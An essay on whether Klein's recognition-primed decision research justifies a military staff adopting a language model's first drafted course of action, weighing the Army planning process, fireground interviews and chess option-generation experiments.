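# Does recognition-primed decision theory justify adopting a language model's first course of action?

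## What is being asked, and why does it matter to a planning staff?

Recognition-primed decision theory is the psychologist Gary Klein's account of how experienced people decide under pressure. They recognise a situation as typical, think of an action that fits it, test that action in imagination if they need to, and act. Usually they consider only one option. Military headquarters teach staff officers to do nearly the opposite, drawing up several plans, playing each one through and comparing them before the commander chooses. A language model can now write a plausible plan in about a minute, so a staff that is short of time may be tempted to adopt the first one without comparing it with others. Klein's finding seems to justify this, and the question is whether it does.

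### The commander, the staff and the plan

A commander has formal authority over a military unit, makes the final decisions and answers for what the unit does. In *The Machine Staff*, Richards and Arrington (2026) say the usual reason for giving a commander a staff is that nobody can absorb all the changing information about the enemy, the ground, the supplies and the unit's own condition, so each staff section tracks part of it and advises the commander. In a US Army battalion, a unit of several hundred soldiers under a lieutenant colonel, the intelligence officer follows the enemy and the operations officer runs the planning.

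Much of their discussion concerns courses of action (COAs), which are broad schemes for accomplishing a mission that haven't yet been worked out into orders. Suppose a battalion receives orders at six in the evening to seize a river crossing by dawn, at about six the next morning. There is one road bridge, and an enemy force of uncertain size holds the far bank. One COA is to drive up the road in the dark and rush the bridge. Another is to pin the defenders down with fire from the near bank while a company wades a ford upstream and takes the bridge from behind. Nobody has decided yet which company will wade, when the artillery will fire, or what to do if the ford is too deep. But the choice between the two schemes determines most of what follows, and a battalion with half its soldiers upstream at four in the morning can't easily switch to the other scheme.

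### The seven steps

The US Army's procedure for getting from the mission to the order is the Military Decision-Making Process, or MDMP. Warrior Rising's *About the Military Decision-Making Process (MDMP)*, which follows Army doctrine, gives its purpose as developing, analysing and comparing alternative COAs, selecting the best and producing an order. Applied to the river crossing, the steps go like this:

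1. Receipt of mission. The order arrives from the headquarters above. The staff collects maps and reports, and the commander decides how to divide up the night.
2. Mission analysis. The staff works out what the battalion has to do, what it knows about the defenders and the river, and what it lacks.
3. COA development. The staff sketches the bridge rush, the ford plan and perhaps a crossing by boat downstream.
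4. COA analysis. The staff wargames each one, which means playing it through move by move against what the enemy will probably do.
5. COA comparison. The staff sets the results side by side, judging them by criteria such as speed and likely losses.
6. COA approval. The commander picks one, changes one or sends the staff back to think again.
7. Orders production. The staff turns the chosen scheme into tasks, timings and supporting plans.

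*A Recognitional Planning Model*, a 1999 paper by Klein and John Schmitt, an author of Marine Corps doctrine, gives three as the usual number of courses of action (COAs). The requirement to have several is also built into the tests for a COA in the Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process*. A COA should be suitable, feasible, acceptable, complete and distinguishable from the others, and a single COA cannot meet the last test.

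This makes sense because the MDMP aims at the best available plan, which The Lightning Press' *Rapid Decision-Making and Synchronization Process (RDSP)* calls "the optimal solution", and nobody can tell whether a plan is the best without comparing it with another. A staff that has seriously worked through the ford plan will also understand the bridge rush better, including its drawbacks.

The procedure is long. Schmitt and Klein counted seventeen steps in mission analysis alone. An Army rule of thumb is that a headquarters should use no more than a third of the available time for its own planning and leave the rest to its subordinates, who have their own plans to make. Under that rule, the battalion at the river should finish its order by ten in the evening, which leaves only four hours for three COAs, three wargames and a comparison. *Integración de la Inteligencia Artificial en la planificación*,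 an article on bringing AI into the MDMP, says that the seven steps often need more time than a staff has, so the staff explores fewer of its own and the enemy's possible actions.

The staff is not always good at the planning process. The Army's Center for Army Lessons Learned warns in a handbook that when a staff does not know the steps well, early errors become more serious as planning goes on. Scott (2024), in *Building a Unit Planning Standard Operating Procedure (PSOP)*, writes for the same centre that many battalion planners are young and inexperienced, and that even the officers who lead them have probably had little practice in running the process. This matters when someone defends a shortcut by pointing to what experts do, because the battalion at the river may have only one expert, and she may be busy.

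Staffs have long coped by skipping formal planning procedures. Schmitt and Klein, drawing on observations of Army, Navy and Marine command posts from 1995 onwards, found that most staff members ignored the formal models in real operations, and even in exercises unless someone was checking. The U.S. Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III*, a lessons-learned paper of January 2026 on large-scale combat, still treats the military decision-making process (MDMP) as the primary planning process, but reports that division staffs struggle to fill their planning cells. So the headquarters that receive a tool meant to do the middle of the process in a minute are short of both time and people.

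### How a language model drafts a COA

Suppose the operations officer opens such a tool at a quarter past six. The text he gives it, called the prompt, consists of the order, the latest intelligence summary, a list of the battalion's companies and vehicles, and a request for a COA that takes the crossing by dawn.

The software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation, until the draft is finished. Alderson (2025), in *Operations Analysis and Artificial Intelligence*, lecture slides from the Naval Postgraduate School, calls language models "token-predicting machines" for this reason. If the tokens of the draft are y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, the probability of getting that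 particular draft is

P(draft | prompt) = P(y₁ | prompt) × P(y₂ | prompt, y₁) × P(y₃ | prompt, y₁, y₂) × …

The formula matters here mainly because it means the draft on the screen is a single draw from an enormous set of drafts that the same model could have written from the same prompt. This draft is the ford plan, but if the operations officer had pressed the button again, he might have got the bridge rush.

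The model can draw only on its training, which took place before tonight, and on whatever the prompt or a connected database supplies. Supplying that information can take a lot of preparation, as an early experiment shows. *How Large-Language Models Can Revolutionize Military Planning* (Jensen and Tadross, 2023) describes Hermes, a model that volunteers from Scale AI adapted for an exercise at the Marine Corps' School of Advanced Warfighting. They loaded it with doctrinal publications, open-source intelligence and academic work on deterrence, and students then questioned it about topics such as how a given country uses its submarines. Newer systems can search for documents themselves, but if none of the documents mention yesterday's rain, the draft will assume the ford is as the map shows it.

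Many recent models also generate a long stretch of reasoning text before they answer, in which they may lay out several schemes, check a marching time, find a mistake and start again. The user typically sees only the final answer, perhaps with a summary of the reasoning. A model that presents one COA may therefore have worked through several.

A machine draft is a COA that a model writes in this way before the commander or the staff has formed one. A model that checks the fuel figures in the lieutenant colonel's own plan is not producing a machine draft, because the plan came first.

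### Who uses these tools now

Most of the public examples are American. On 31 August 2026, the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, launched ChatGPT Mil, a version of OpenAI's chatbot, on its GenAI.mil platform. *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that staff may use it with controlled unclassified information. Richards and Arrington list document-heavy planning among the work it can now help with.

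Two months earlier, the department had launched a more ambitious system. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes AI agents, programs that carry out a chain of tasks with little prompting. These agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". US Pacific, Southern and European Commands are partners in the project, and MeriTalk, which covers government technology, lists operational planning among the system's intended uses. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* advertises planning agents and cites work at the Pacific and European commands. The 36 percent is the vendor's own figure.

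The military services are using or testing AI to develop and analyze courses of action (COAs). *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) quotes Eliahu Niewood, who directs studies and analysis for the Department of the Air Force, speaking on 30 November 2026 of "the same tools we are using" to explore COAs for American forces. He said he planned to apply them to the simulated enemy as well. Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026) reports that the Army's Command and General Staff College has used language models in the wargaming part of the military decision-making process (MDMP). Canadian and British operators joined Americans in a 2025 Air Force experiment with machine-written COAs near Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada.

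*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, in the 2026 campaign against Iran. That alone doesn't show that Claude drafted a course of action. Most of the other evidence comes from press releases, trade coverage and advertising, which show that the tools exist and that senior people want planners to use them. It is much harder to see from outside how a tired staff treats a model's draft.

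### The defence

Imagine that the operations officer at the river takes the ford plan to the commander at half past six and proposes to start writing orders. A colleague objects that the staff has looked at only one COA. He has a reply ready, and it goes roughly like this:

1. Experienced commanders usually consider one option, and they often do well.
2. So there is nothing wrong with considering only one option.
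3. The model has supplied one option, and a decent one by the look of it.
4. So the staff may take it and get on with the orders.

An officer who wants to skip the three-COA rule can find credible support in Schmitt and Klein. They write that decision makers in natural settings take options one at a time until they find one they think will work, "often the first one considered". They also call procedures that require multiple COAs artificial and say that, in their observation, such procedures do not improve plans.

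Still, the argument moves from an option that an experienced commander thought of to one that a model supplied, without a reason why the source shouldn't matter. It also omits what anyone did with the option between seeing it and adopting it. This omission causes confusion because "single-option planning with a language model" can describe three quite different practices.

### Three practices

The staff might read the ford plan, think it sounds right, and write the orders without changing it. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe something similar in a wargame at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025. One team had Donovan, a Scale AI system running OpenAI's GPT-4o. The organisers had discouraged the team from using it at the outset, and the players turned to it as soon as the rules allowed. Its initial recommendation ignored limits on resources but looked valid,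 and the team built on it. About thirty minutes into play the players realised that the plan was flawed, and even then one of them deferred to it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." They nearly lost the game because of the delay. GPT-4o is an old model, and Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, so the case is a poor guide to how often today's models ignore resource limits. It is better evidence that trained staff officers can adopt a machine's draft without checking whether they have the means to carry it out.

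Alternatively, the staff might adopt the draft after people have tested it. For the ford plan, someone finds out how deep the water is tonight, someone else times the march, and the intelligence officer plays the enemy commander and looks for a way to catch the company midstream. The staff adopts the plan more or less unchanged if it survives and drops it if it fails. Jensen and Tadross had this sort of work in mind when they wrote, after the Hermes exercise, that "falsification is still a human responsibility". The plan must be able to fail the test, so reading the draft and finding it persuasive isn't enough. Having a second language model wargame the plan may be useful, but it counts as a test only if people examine the result closely enough that they could reject the plan.

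Or the staff might use the draft as a starting concept and rework it. It might keep the upstream crossing but add a feint along the road and move the artillery fire an hour earlier, or its argument over the ford might lead to a different plan. In the Nellis experiment, the machine produced a starting point and experienced operators finished it. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, reports that the tools produced COAs for air and multi-domain operations in under a minute, while people typically took around nineteen minutes. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. Some of the tools may not have been language models, and Richards and Arrington point out that the vendor behind the best result had cleaned up and translated the data beforehand.

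Testing overlaps with reworking, since a staff that finds a flaw in a plan will usually try to fix it before discarding the plan. Adopting the draft untested is more clearly different from both, but the everyday defence tends to blur that difference. The operations officer wants permission to start writing orders at half past six. If his colleague presses him, he may say that the staff will look the plan over, or that the draft is only a starting point, but both replies describe more work than he proposed.

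Human approval doesn't show which practice a staff is using. The Department of War promises in its Agent Network release that commanders will "remain in charge of every decision", and the MDMP has always had an approval step. From the Green Notebook's *Field Grade Tales From a Former OC/T* (2018), a former Army trainer's account, describes staff officers at that step hoping the commander will agree and not ask for a new COA. A lieutenant colonel who reads the ford plan once and signs it has approved it, but she may not have tested it.

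## How does an experienced commander decide with only one option?

The operations officer's first premise, that experienced commanders usually consider one option and often do well, comes from research on firefighters. In 1985 the US Army hired Klein's research firm to study how skilled people decide when they have very little time, and the firm went to fire departments in Ohio and Indianapolis. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, began with the usual laboratory definition of a decision as choosing one option from two or more. They guessed that a commander in a hurry would compare only two options, which they thought was a radical idea.

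Klein's initial hypothesis turned out to be too conservative, because the officers rarely saw themselves as choosing between options. ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* recounts that the first fire chief Klein interviewed said he didn't make decisions and just followed protocol. When Klein asked to see the protocol, the chief admitted that it wasn't written down.

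### The interviews and the count

Twenty-six officers took part, with an average of 23 years of firefighting and a minimum of twelve. In an interview of about two hours, each described a difficult or unusual incident, usually a fire. The officer first told the whole story without interruption. The interviewers then built a timeline and went back over it with him, asking what he had seen at each stage, what he was trying to achieve, what else he had considered and where a less experienced officer might have gone wrong.

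In *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, Klein and MacGregor (1988) explain why they prefer to study unusual incidents. Routine work becomes automatic, so experts have little to say about it, and in a completely new situation they are novices. Klein and MacGregor wanted cases in between, where the officer needed his experience and could still describe how he used it.

The interviewers counted decision points, moments when the officer could have done something else, whether or not that occurred to him. If he couldn't name an alternative, they asked what a novice might be foolish enough to try, or suggested something themselves. They coded how the officer had settled each of the 156 decision points. At 127, or 81 percent, he had recognised the situation as typical of a familiar kind and knew from that what to do. At 18, or under 12 percent, he had consciously compared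 options. At the other 11, he had faced something unfamiliar and had to invent a response. Officers settled 78 percent of the points in less than a minute.

Even the comparisons were simple. One officer had to get a firefighter into an attic after the stairs had burned away. He could use what was left of the stair frame or a hand ladder, and he chose the ladder because it was safer. Nobody scored options against a list of criteria, as a staff does in the fifth step of the MDMP.

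Twenty-two of the decision points came from one fire that went very differently. In midwinter an oil tank ruptured and ignited at a rural pumping station, and the crews, who came from six small towns, had never fought a fire like it. They argued for two days and spent the third planning. They contained the fire after a week, largely because they had brought in consultants who knew such fires. "Our heads were like stone," the commander said of the time before the consultants came. At 12 of the 22 points the officers compared options or had to invent one. They had rank and years of service but no experience of this kind of fire, so they often could not recognize what to do.

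Leaving out the pumping station fire raises the share of decision points handled by recognition to 117 of 134, or 87 percent. ShadowBox Training, Klein's own company, uses the higher figure and says that most of the exceptions came from that fire, but by the original count only 12 of the 29 did.

### What recognition gives the commander

Klein explains these results with the RPD model. An experienced commander has built up a large stock of patterns, and she matches the scene to one of them. Klein (2008), in *Naturalistic Decision Making*, lists four things that come with a match. At a house fire, for example, the commander knows which goals are plausible, such as saving the building or only getting the people out. She knows which cues are relevant, such as the colour of the smoke. She has expectancies, which are beliefs about what she should see next if she has read the situation correctly.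 Once water reaches the heart of the fire, the smoke should turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds. She also knows the typical action, which might be to take a hose in through the front door.

The pattern a commander recognizes is rarely a memory of one particular fire. Klein and colleagues asked specifically about such memories and found only three. In one, an officer saw a billboard above a burning building, remembered another that had fallen during a fire, and moved the crowd back. Apart from these cases, hundreds of house fires had merged into a general sense of how house fires go.

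Expectancies matter because they can show the commander that she has matched the scene to the wrong pattern. A captain led his crew into a burning house, found flames at the back and sprayed them. The water should have cooled the room, but the room stayed intensely hot and was strangely quiet. He had no idea what was going on, and he ordered everyone out. Within about a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire was in the basement, which explained the heat, the quiet and why the water had done so little. The captain credited a sixth sense, while Klein and colleagues attribute his order to the mismatch between what he expected and what he found. That mismatch was enough to show that his first account of the fire was wrong, even though he didn't have a correct one.

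People can also ignore the mismatch. In *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting*, a talk to a firefighters' workshop, Klein (1995) looked for the causes of 25 poor decisions. Lack of experience was by far the most common cause, and a smaller number of the decisions came from a lack of timely information. In a third group, the decision maker had all the information but explained away each cue that didn't fit.

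### Simple match, diagnosis and evaluation

Klein has revised the model. In their 1988 paper, Klein and MacGregor sorted cases by how much the commander checked an action before taking it. The commander might carry it out at once, think it through first, or consider several actions one at a time. By 1995 Klein had also included cases where the commander is unsure what the situation is, which gives the model its three present variants.

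In the simplest case, a straight match, the commander recognizes a familiar kind of situation and knows what to do. An officer told Klein that at a conventional house fire he had parked the truck, got out the hoses and gone in. Klein asked why he hadn't fought it from outside. The officer said he obviously had to go in, because water from outside would have driven the fire deeper into the house. He had taken the structure of the house and the distance to other buildings into account, but he never noticed a second option.

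In the second variant, the situation is unclear or an expectancy fails, and the commander has to diagnose what is happening. One captain answered a call about a basement fire in an apartment building. He saw no smoke at the front, went down to the basement and found flames climbing the laundry chute. He judged that he could contain the fire and sent hoses in to get above it. His crews reported that it was already past the first floor, then the second, then the third. He went back to the front and saw that it had reached the fourth. He pictured how the fire must have gone up the chute, hit the top ceiling and spread along the hall towards the front stairs. This explanation fitted what he was seeing, so he changed his goal from putting out the fire to getting the residents out, and called for more crews. The new action followed from his revised view of the situation, without any comparison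 of plans.

In the third variant, the commander understands the situation but isn't sure the typical response will work, so she tests it by mental simulation, imagining step by step how it would unfold here. A rescue commander found an unconscious driver in a crashed car with jammed doors. The standard procedure was to cut him out with a hydraulic tool, and firefighters were shouting for it. The commander noticed that the roof supports had been severed and thought of pushing the roof off and lifting the man out. He imagined the angle of the lift, how to support the driver's back and how to turn him. He ran through the plan at least twice, found no problem and gave the order, and it worked.

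If the action works in the simulation, the commander carries it out. If it nearly works, she modifies it. If she can't repair it, she rejects it and simulates the next most typical one. This is serial evaluation, in which she judges each option without comparing it with the others. She stops at the first one that is good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. Fires grow exponentially, so an adequate action now may well be worth more than a better one in ten minutes.

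### A rescue from an overpass

In one case from the 1988 report, a rescue squad lieutenant went through the loop several times. He and his squad were called to a highway overpass on a winter evening. A woman had come off the overpass and was lying semi-conscious and face down across the metal bars of a road sign, above the traffic. Two of his crew climbed out and held her.

The commander knew he had to secure the woman before she slid off, without losing any of his own people. He foresaw that someone might fall, so he sent a ladder truck to the road below to block traffic and raise its ladder. The typical action was to fit a Kingsley harness, which snaps quickly onto a victim from the front.

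But the woman was face down. He imagined moving her into position for the harness and realised that this would endanger both her and his crew. He imagined attaching it from behind and decided that it would put too much strain on her back, which tests the next day confirmed. He rejected the harness, then rejected the next standard device, a Howd strap, for the same reasons, because it also attaches from the front. He looked for another way to use the strap but found none simple enough to talk his crew through. Then he thought of the ladder belt, which firefighters wear to clip themselves to a ladder. It goes on easily from behind and has only one buckle. He ordered it brought out less than a minute after he had arrived.

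The ladder belt failed because it was made for firefighters in thick protective coats. Even at its tightest setting, it was too large for a slender woman in a light jacket, and she slipped through it and fell into the arms of the crew on the ladder below. A rope around her wrists would have held her, but firefighters no longer thought of rope as a main rescue tool, and the lieutenant didn't think of using one until afterwards.

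Through mental simulation, he found real faults in the harness and the strap but missed one in the belt. He could test only what he thought to imagine, and he hadn't thought about the woman's size. She survived because he had prepared for a fall. A formal comparison of the devices he considered wouldn't have produced the right answer either, because the rope wasn't among them.

### Why the shares differ between studies

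In 1987 Roberta Calderwood, Beth Crandall and Klein followed up the first study by comparing very experienced fire commanders with relatively inexperienced ones. Summarising the results in *Distributed Decision Making in Wildland Firefighting*, Taynor, Klein and Thordsen (1990) report that the commanders compared options at less than 12.5 percent of the decision points, close to the first study's share. They also report that the novices deliberated more over options than the experts did, and that when commanders deliberated, they more often considered what was happening than what to do.

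Taynor and colleagues studied 17 highly experienced managers of a large forest fire. The managers relied on recognition throughout at only 51 percent of 110 decision points, and they compared options at 45 percent.

Part of the difference comes from how decisions were coded. In the first study, each decision point got only one code, so if a commander weighed two readings of a fire and then acted at once on the one he chose, the point counted as recognition. The later studies coded the reading of the situation separately from the choice of action, so the same behaviour at the forest fire would have counted as a comparison. The first study's 81 percent would therefore be higher than the forest fire's 51 percent even if both groups had behaved the same way.

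The forest managers also had more time, and they had to coordinate thousands of firefighters and deal with landowners and other agencies. They compared options in 38 percent of decisions about the fire or the manager's own job, and in 61 percent of organisational decisions, which often involved negotiating with other people. The forest fire is probably the better guide to a battalion headquarters, because its managers seldom saw the fire themselves and at 88 percent of the decision points depended on what other people had told them.

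### How far to trust the interviews

These studies rely mostly on officers' accounts of their own thinking, sometimes given long afterwards. The captain in the hot, quiet house was describing a fire from ten years earlier. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson criticized this kind of evidence, arguing from experiments that people often have little awareness of what influences their responses. An officer who considered a second option for two seconds could also easily forget it. Klein and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They treat the interviews as a source of hypotheses and say that the data are not "firm evidence supporting our model".

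The researchers first asked about rules, calculation and the weighing of options, and turned to other descriptions only when they couldn't get those. That is a fair reply to the suspicion that officers told them what they wanted to hear. The forest study also offers some evidence about memory. If people were forgetting their deliberation, later interviews should have contained more instant decisions. But the managers had recognised the situation at once and acted automatically at 38 percent of the points that interviewers asked about during the fire, and at 23 percent of those they asked about three or five months later, though the difference was not statistically significant.

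The definition of a decision point is a bigger problem. Interviewers could count a moment as a decision point even if the officer had seen no alternative, as long as they could think of one themselves. The harder they looked for such moments, the higher the share of decisions made without comparing options would be. The first study also had no formal check on whether two coders would agree, although in the forest study two coders agreed on 94 percent of the action codes for 18 decision points. It seems safe to conclude that experienced fire commanders seldom compare options, but the exact percentage deserves much less weight.

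It is also unclear how expert the officers were. Some fire departments chose which officers the researchers could interview, and the officers qualified as experts by rank, experience and standing. Klein and MacGregor concede that rank and years of service don't always reflect performance as well as one would like.

The biggest gap for the operations officer's argument is that nobody independently measured whether the commanders' choices were good. Klein and colleagues say they were studying how commanders decided, not whether they were correct, and they found some errors of judgement. The officer's premise is that experienced commanders usually consider one option and often do well. The fireground interviews support the first part much better than the second. Later experiments, beginning with chess players, tested the quality of first options directly.

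Work in other fields gives the first half more support. Rasmussen (1993), in *Deciding and Doing*, describes hospital meetings at which doctors and nurses plan operations. They share what they know about a patient until the surgeon in charge can settle the plan, and no one mentions an alternative. In the next chapter of the same book, Raanan Lipshitz lists more studies that found people deciding without choosing between alternatives. One researcher observed senior executives, another observed parole officers and ran experiments to check what he saw, and a third read the minutes of US National Security Council meetings during the Cuban missile crisis. Minutes and direct observation add more support than further interviews by Klein's team would, because they don't depend on people's memory of their own thoughts, but they don't show that the decisions were good.

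There is less evidence for the four products of recognition. In *Fireground Decision-Making*, an applied research paper in the US Fire Administration's collection, experienced commanders read typical fire scenarios and identified the goals, cues, expectancies and actions that went with them. Their answers were highly consistent, which suggests they shared the same patterns. But the study was designed to collect those four things, so it can't show that all four come to mind unprompted at a real fire.

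### What the theory claims

Klein and MacGregor call the recognition-primed decision model "essentially descriptive" and say that it doesn't ensure optimal results. It describes how skilled people decide in situations they know. Someone who hasn't learned the patterns in those situations can also act on their first idea, but the model gives no reason to expect that idea to be good.

Klein and colleagues thought it useless to require commanders under severe time pressure to compare options. They suggested that, when time was short, computer aids that supplied options would go unused or make performance worse, while aids that improved the commander's grasp of the situation would help. They hadn't tested this prediction, and the computers of 1988 were far cruder than today's.

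The officers reported no conscious evaluation at most of the 127 recognition points, so someone defending an untested plan can fairly say that experts often don't test theirs either. But those officers had recognised the situation for themselves, and they knew what they should see next if they were right. Klein argues that relying on pattern matching alone would be too risky, because it sometimes produces flawed options, and that deliberating over everything would be too slow.

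A commander uses mental simulation to check a plan before acting, and expectancies to check her reading of the situation once the plan is under way. If the lieutenant colonel at the river had thought of the ford plan herself, she could simulate it before midnight and see that the company would be in the water at moonrise. Her expectancies would matter later, when the first soldier steps into the river and reports that it is up to his chest. If she had expected it to reach his knees, she would know at once that she had misread the river.

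## When is the first option that comes to mind a good one?

A commander who considers only one option loses little if her better ideas usually come to her first, but she may lose a lot if her ideas come in no particular order. The fireground interviews don't show which is the case, because nobody graded the options. Researchers can test this in chess and ball games by asking players for their ideas in the order they occur and then scoring each one.

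A small example shows how much depends on the order. Suppose the lieutenant colonel at the river will think of two schemes, one worth 8 points and the other worth 3, without knowing which is which. Let p be the chance that the better scheme comes to mind first, and let r be the chance that she would pick the better one if she compared them. On average,

value of taking the first = 8p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 5p

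value of comparing = 8r + 3(1 − r) = 3 + 5r

If the better scheme comes first nine times in ten (p = 0.9), taking the first is worth 7.5. If she is tired and would compare correctly only eight times in ten, comparing is worth 7 and takes her an extra hour. But if the two schemes are equally likely to come first, taking the first is worth only 5.5, and even a mediocre comparison does better. So considering one option can be better than comparing two if p is high.

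In *Take The First*, Johnson and Raab (2003) named the take-the-first rule, in which a person thinks of a few options and then chooses the one that came to mind earliest. They objected that decision experiments usually give people a set of alternatives, which leaves out how people come up with options. *Decision making in developing soccer players* limits the rule to familiar but ill-defined tasks, where the person knows the kind of situation well but there is no single correct answer. The order in which options come to mind is supposed to come from experience, because actions that suit a familiar kind of situation occur to the person first.

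### Early tests in chess and handball

The idea goes back to the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who studied chess players in the 1940s. He found that grandmasters quickly picked out the most promising moves. Mediocre players often didn't consider the best moves at all, so comparing their options more carefully wouldn't have helped them much.

*Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess* (Klein, Wolf and colleagues, 1995) tested whether experienced players' first ideas are good. The researchers gave chess players positions, recorded the moves that occurred to them, and rated their quality. The first moves were much better than chance would predict. Klein takes this to support his claim that an experienced person's first option is usually satisfactory.

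Chance is a low standard, though. A middle-game position may allow thirty or forty legal moves, many of which lose a piece, so even a modest club player should do better than a random choice. The result rules out that players produce moves at random and sort them afterwards, but it doesn't show that the first move is better than the second or third, which is what a high p would mean.

Johnson and Raab came closer to testing that. They asked handball players for the first action that came to mind in a game situation, then for any others, and finally for the best of them. The players typically stopped after three or four options and chose the first one more than 60 percent of the time. If they had picked at random, they would have chosen it only 25 to 33 percent of the time.

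Players can prefer a bad first idea, so that figure alone doesn't show that their first ideas were good. But when skilled players dropped their first option for a later one, the later one was significantly worse, so in the example's terms their p was high but their r was not.

*Expertise-Based Differences in Search and Option-Generation Strategies* (Raab and Johnson, 2007) reports a two-year follow-up study that compared handball players of several skill levels and tracked their eye movements. Later work by Raab's group cites it as evidence that taking the first option works well only for highly skilled players. The chess experiments that followed support the same conclusion, with better measures of skill and option quality.

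### Masters and everyone else

For *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?*, Medvegy, Raab and colleagues (2022) tested 34 chess players, most of them at the 2019 European university championship in Budapest. Chess suits this work because every serious player has an Elo rating, calculated from wins and losses against other rated players, so researchers don't have to judge expertise by rank or reputation, as the fireground researchers did.

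Each player saw four positions: two tactical ones, where the best move began a concrete sequence and a mistake could lose the game, and two strategic ones, with more room for long-term plans. The player had 15 seconds to write down a move, another 45 seconds to list other candidate moves, and then four minutes to calculate and make a final choice. Two grandmasters, using the chess program Stockfish, scored the moves on a scale from 1 to 5, where 1 was a losing blunder, 3 kept the position balanced, and 5 was the best move available.

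| Group | Players | Average Elo rating | Average move quality | Average moves listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masters | 10 | 2,506 | 3.75 | 3.58 |
| Experts | 14 | 2,227 | 3.26 | 3.04 |
| Advanced players | 10 | 1,659 | 2.60 | 2.75 |

The players averaged 3.11 moves overall. Among the masters, the first move was significantly better than the second and third, which didn't differ from each other. Take-the-first depends on this pattern. Neither of the other groups showed it, although the group called experts had an average rating of 2,227 and included seven players with international titles.

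The extra four minutes raised average quality across all players from 3.05 to 3.36. But masters did about as well in 15 seconds as with the extra time, so most of the gain came from the two weaker groups.

These findings support trusting a master, but they rest on ten masters and four positions. With so few people, failing to find a difference between fast and slow moves is weak evidence that none exists. The test for whether extra time helped some groups more than others fell just short of statistical significance (p = .07). The weaker groups also left many of the second and third slots blank, which Medvegy and colleagues acknowledge may have hidden an ordering in those groups' moves.

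### The 2026 replication

*Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent* (Raab, Klenk and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 92 members of the German Chess Association, aged 9 to 72. The researchers recruited weaker players, aiming for an average Elo rating below 2,000, to find out how much skill the rule requires. The players saw the same four positions with the same time limits, but in an online survey.

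These players produced 2.2 options on average and ended up choosing their first in 37.3 percent of cases. Raab and colleagues conclude that the players do rely on take-the-first. That is hard to accept, because someone picking at random from two or three moves would choose the first one 33 to 50 percent of the time. Unlike the handball players' 60 percent, 37.3 percent is not well above chance.

The first move also scored only slightly higher on average than the later moves, and the difference was not significant (p = .159), even though the sample was almost three times as large as the original one. Raab and colleagues accept that the rule becomes reliable only at higher levels of skill.

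They also predicted that players would rely on the first move more in tactical positions than in strategic ones, but players kept their first move in 28 percent of the tactical cases and 47 percent of the strategic ones. This makes sense if four minutes of calculation is more likely to expose a fault in the first move in a tactical position, where one wrong move can be decisive.

### Were the quick moves really no worse?

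Raab and colleagues also say that intuitive choices "were not worse than deliberate ones". This would matter a great deal to a hurried staff, since it would mean that even middling players lose nothing by moving quickly. Their own table of results points the other way:

| Measure | Within 15 seconds | With more time |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters' rating | 2.32 | 2.93 |
| Stockfish's evaluation | −1.14 | −0.60 |
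| Share of best moves | 7% | 13% |

On the grandmasters' scale, the players' moves improved from a little above "inaccurate move that might cause problems" to almost holding the balance. The slower moves were better by about half a pawn according to Stockfish, which measures advantage roughly in pawns.

Could a gap of 0.61 rating points be luck? The significance tests in the table don't answer this, because they compare tactical positions with strategic ones and never compare fast moves with slow ones. A rough check is possible from the standard deviations, which are 1.38 for the fast moves and 1.29 for the slow ones. Suppose, cautiously, that each of the 92 players counts only once and that a player's fast and slow scores are unrelated. The standard error of the difference is then

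√(1.38²/92 + 1.29²/92) ≈ 0.20

The gap is about three times that, so luck is unlikely to explain it. Raab and colleagues report finding no significant effects when they subtracted one set of scores from the other, but the supplementary table they cite for this instead relates players' ratings to the quality of their moves. Medvegy and colleagues made nearly the same claim in 2022, but only about masters. The data support it for masters but not for the weaker players studied in 2026.

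The supplement also casts doubt on how good the players' ideas were. In the first position, the 92 players settled on 14 different moves. By Stockfish's evaluation, only one of these left White ahead, and the other 13 left White behind by more than a pawn. Raab and colleagues nonetheless describe the choices across the four positions as plausible and high-quality.

The scoring calls for some caution. The grandmasters gave one of those 13 moves 4 points out of 5, and in the second position Stockfish rated other moves above the one they had marked as best. The online format may also have hurt the players' performance, as some complained that they had too little time to calculate and type in their variations. But the claim about quick moves still lacks support, since the slower moves scored better on both measures.

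### Strong players still search

Stronger players did not list fewer moves in either chess experiment, although the researchers had predicted they would. If skill were only recognition, the best players would list the fewest moves and gain nothing from thinking longer. In the 2022 experiment, masters listed the most moves, though the difference between groups was not significant. In the 2026 experiment, stronger players listed significantly more moves in both tactical positions on every rating that Raab and colleagues tried, with correlations from .25 to .46. The link was weaker in the strategic positions and disappeared for some ratings.

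More time to think helps strong players too. J. H. Moxley and colleagues gave expert players complex positions and varied how long they could think. eSchool News' *Is the power of intuition overrated?* (2012) concludes that "you're better off thinking". The stronger of Moxley's two groups had an average rating of 2,194, close to that of the middle group in Budapest, and benefited from extra deliberation just as the weaker group did. If there is a level at which more time stops helping, it seems to lie above that.

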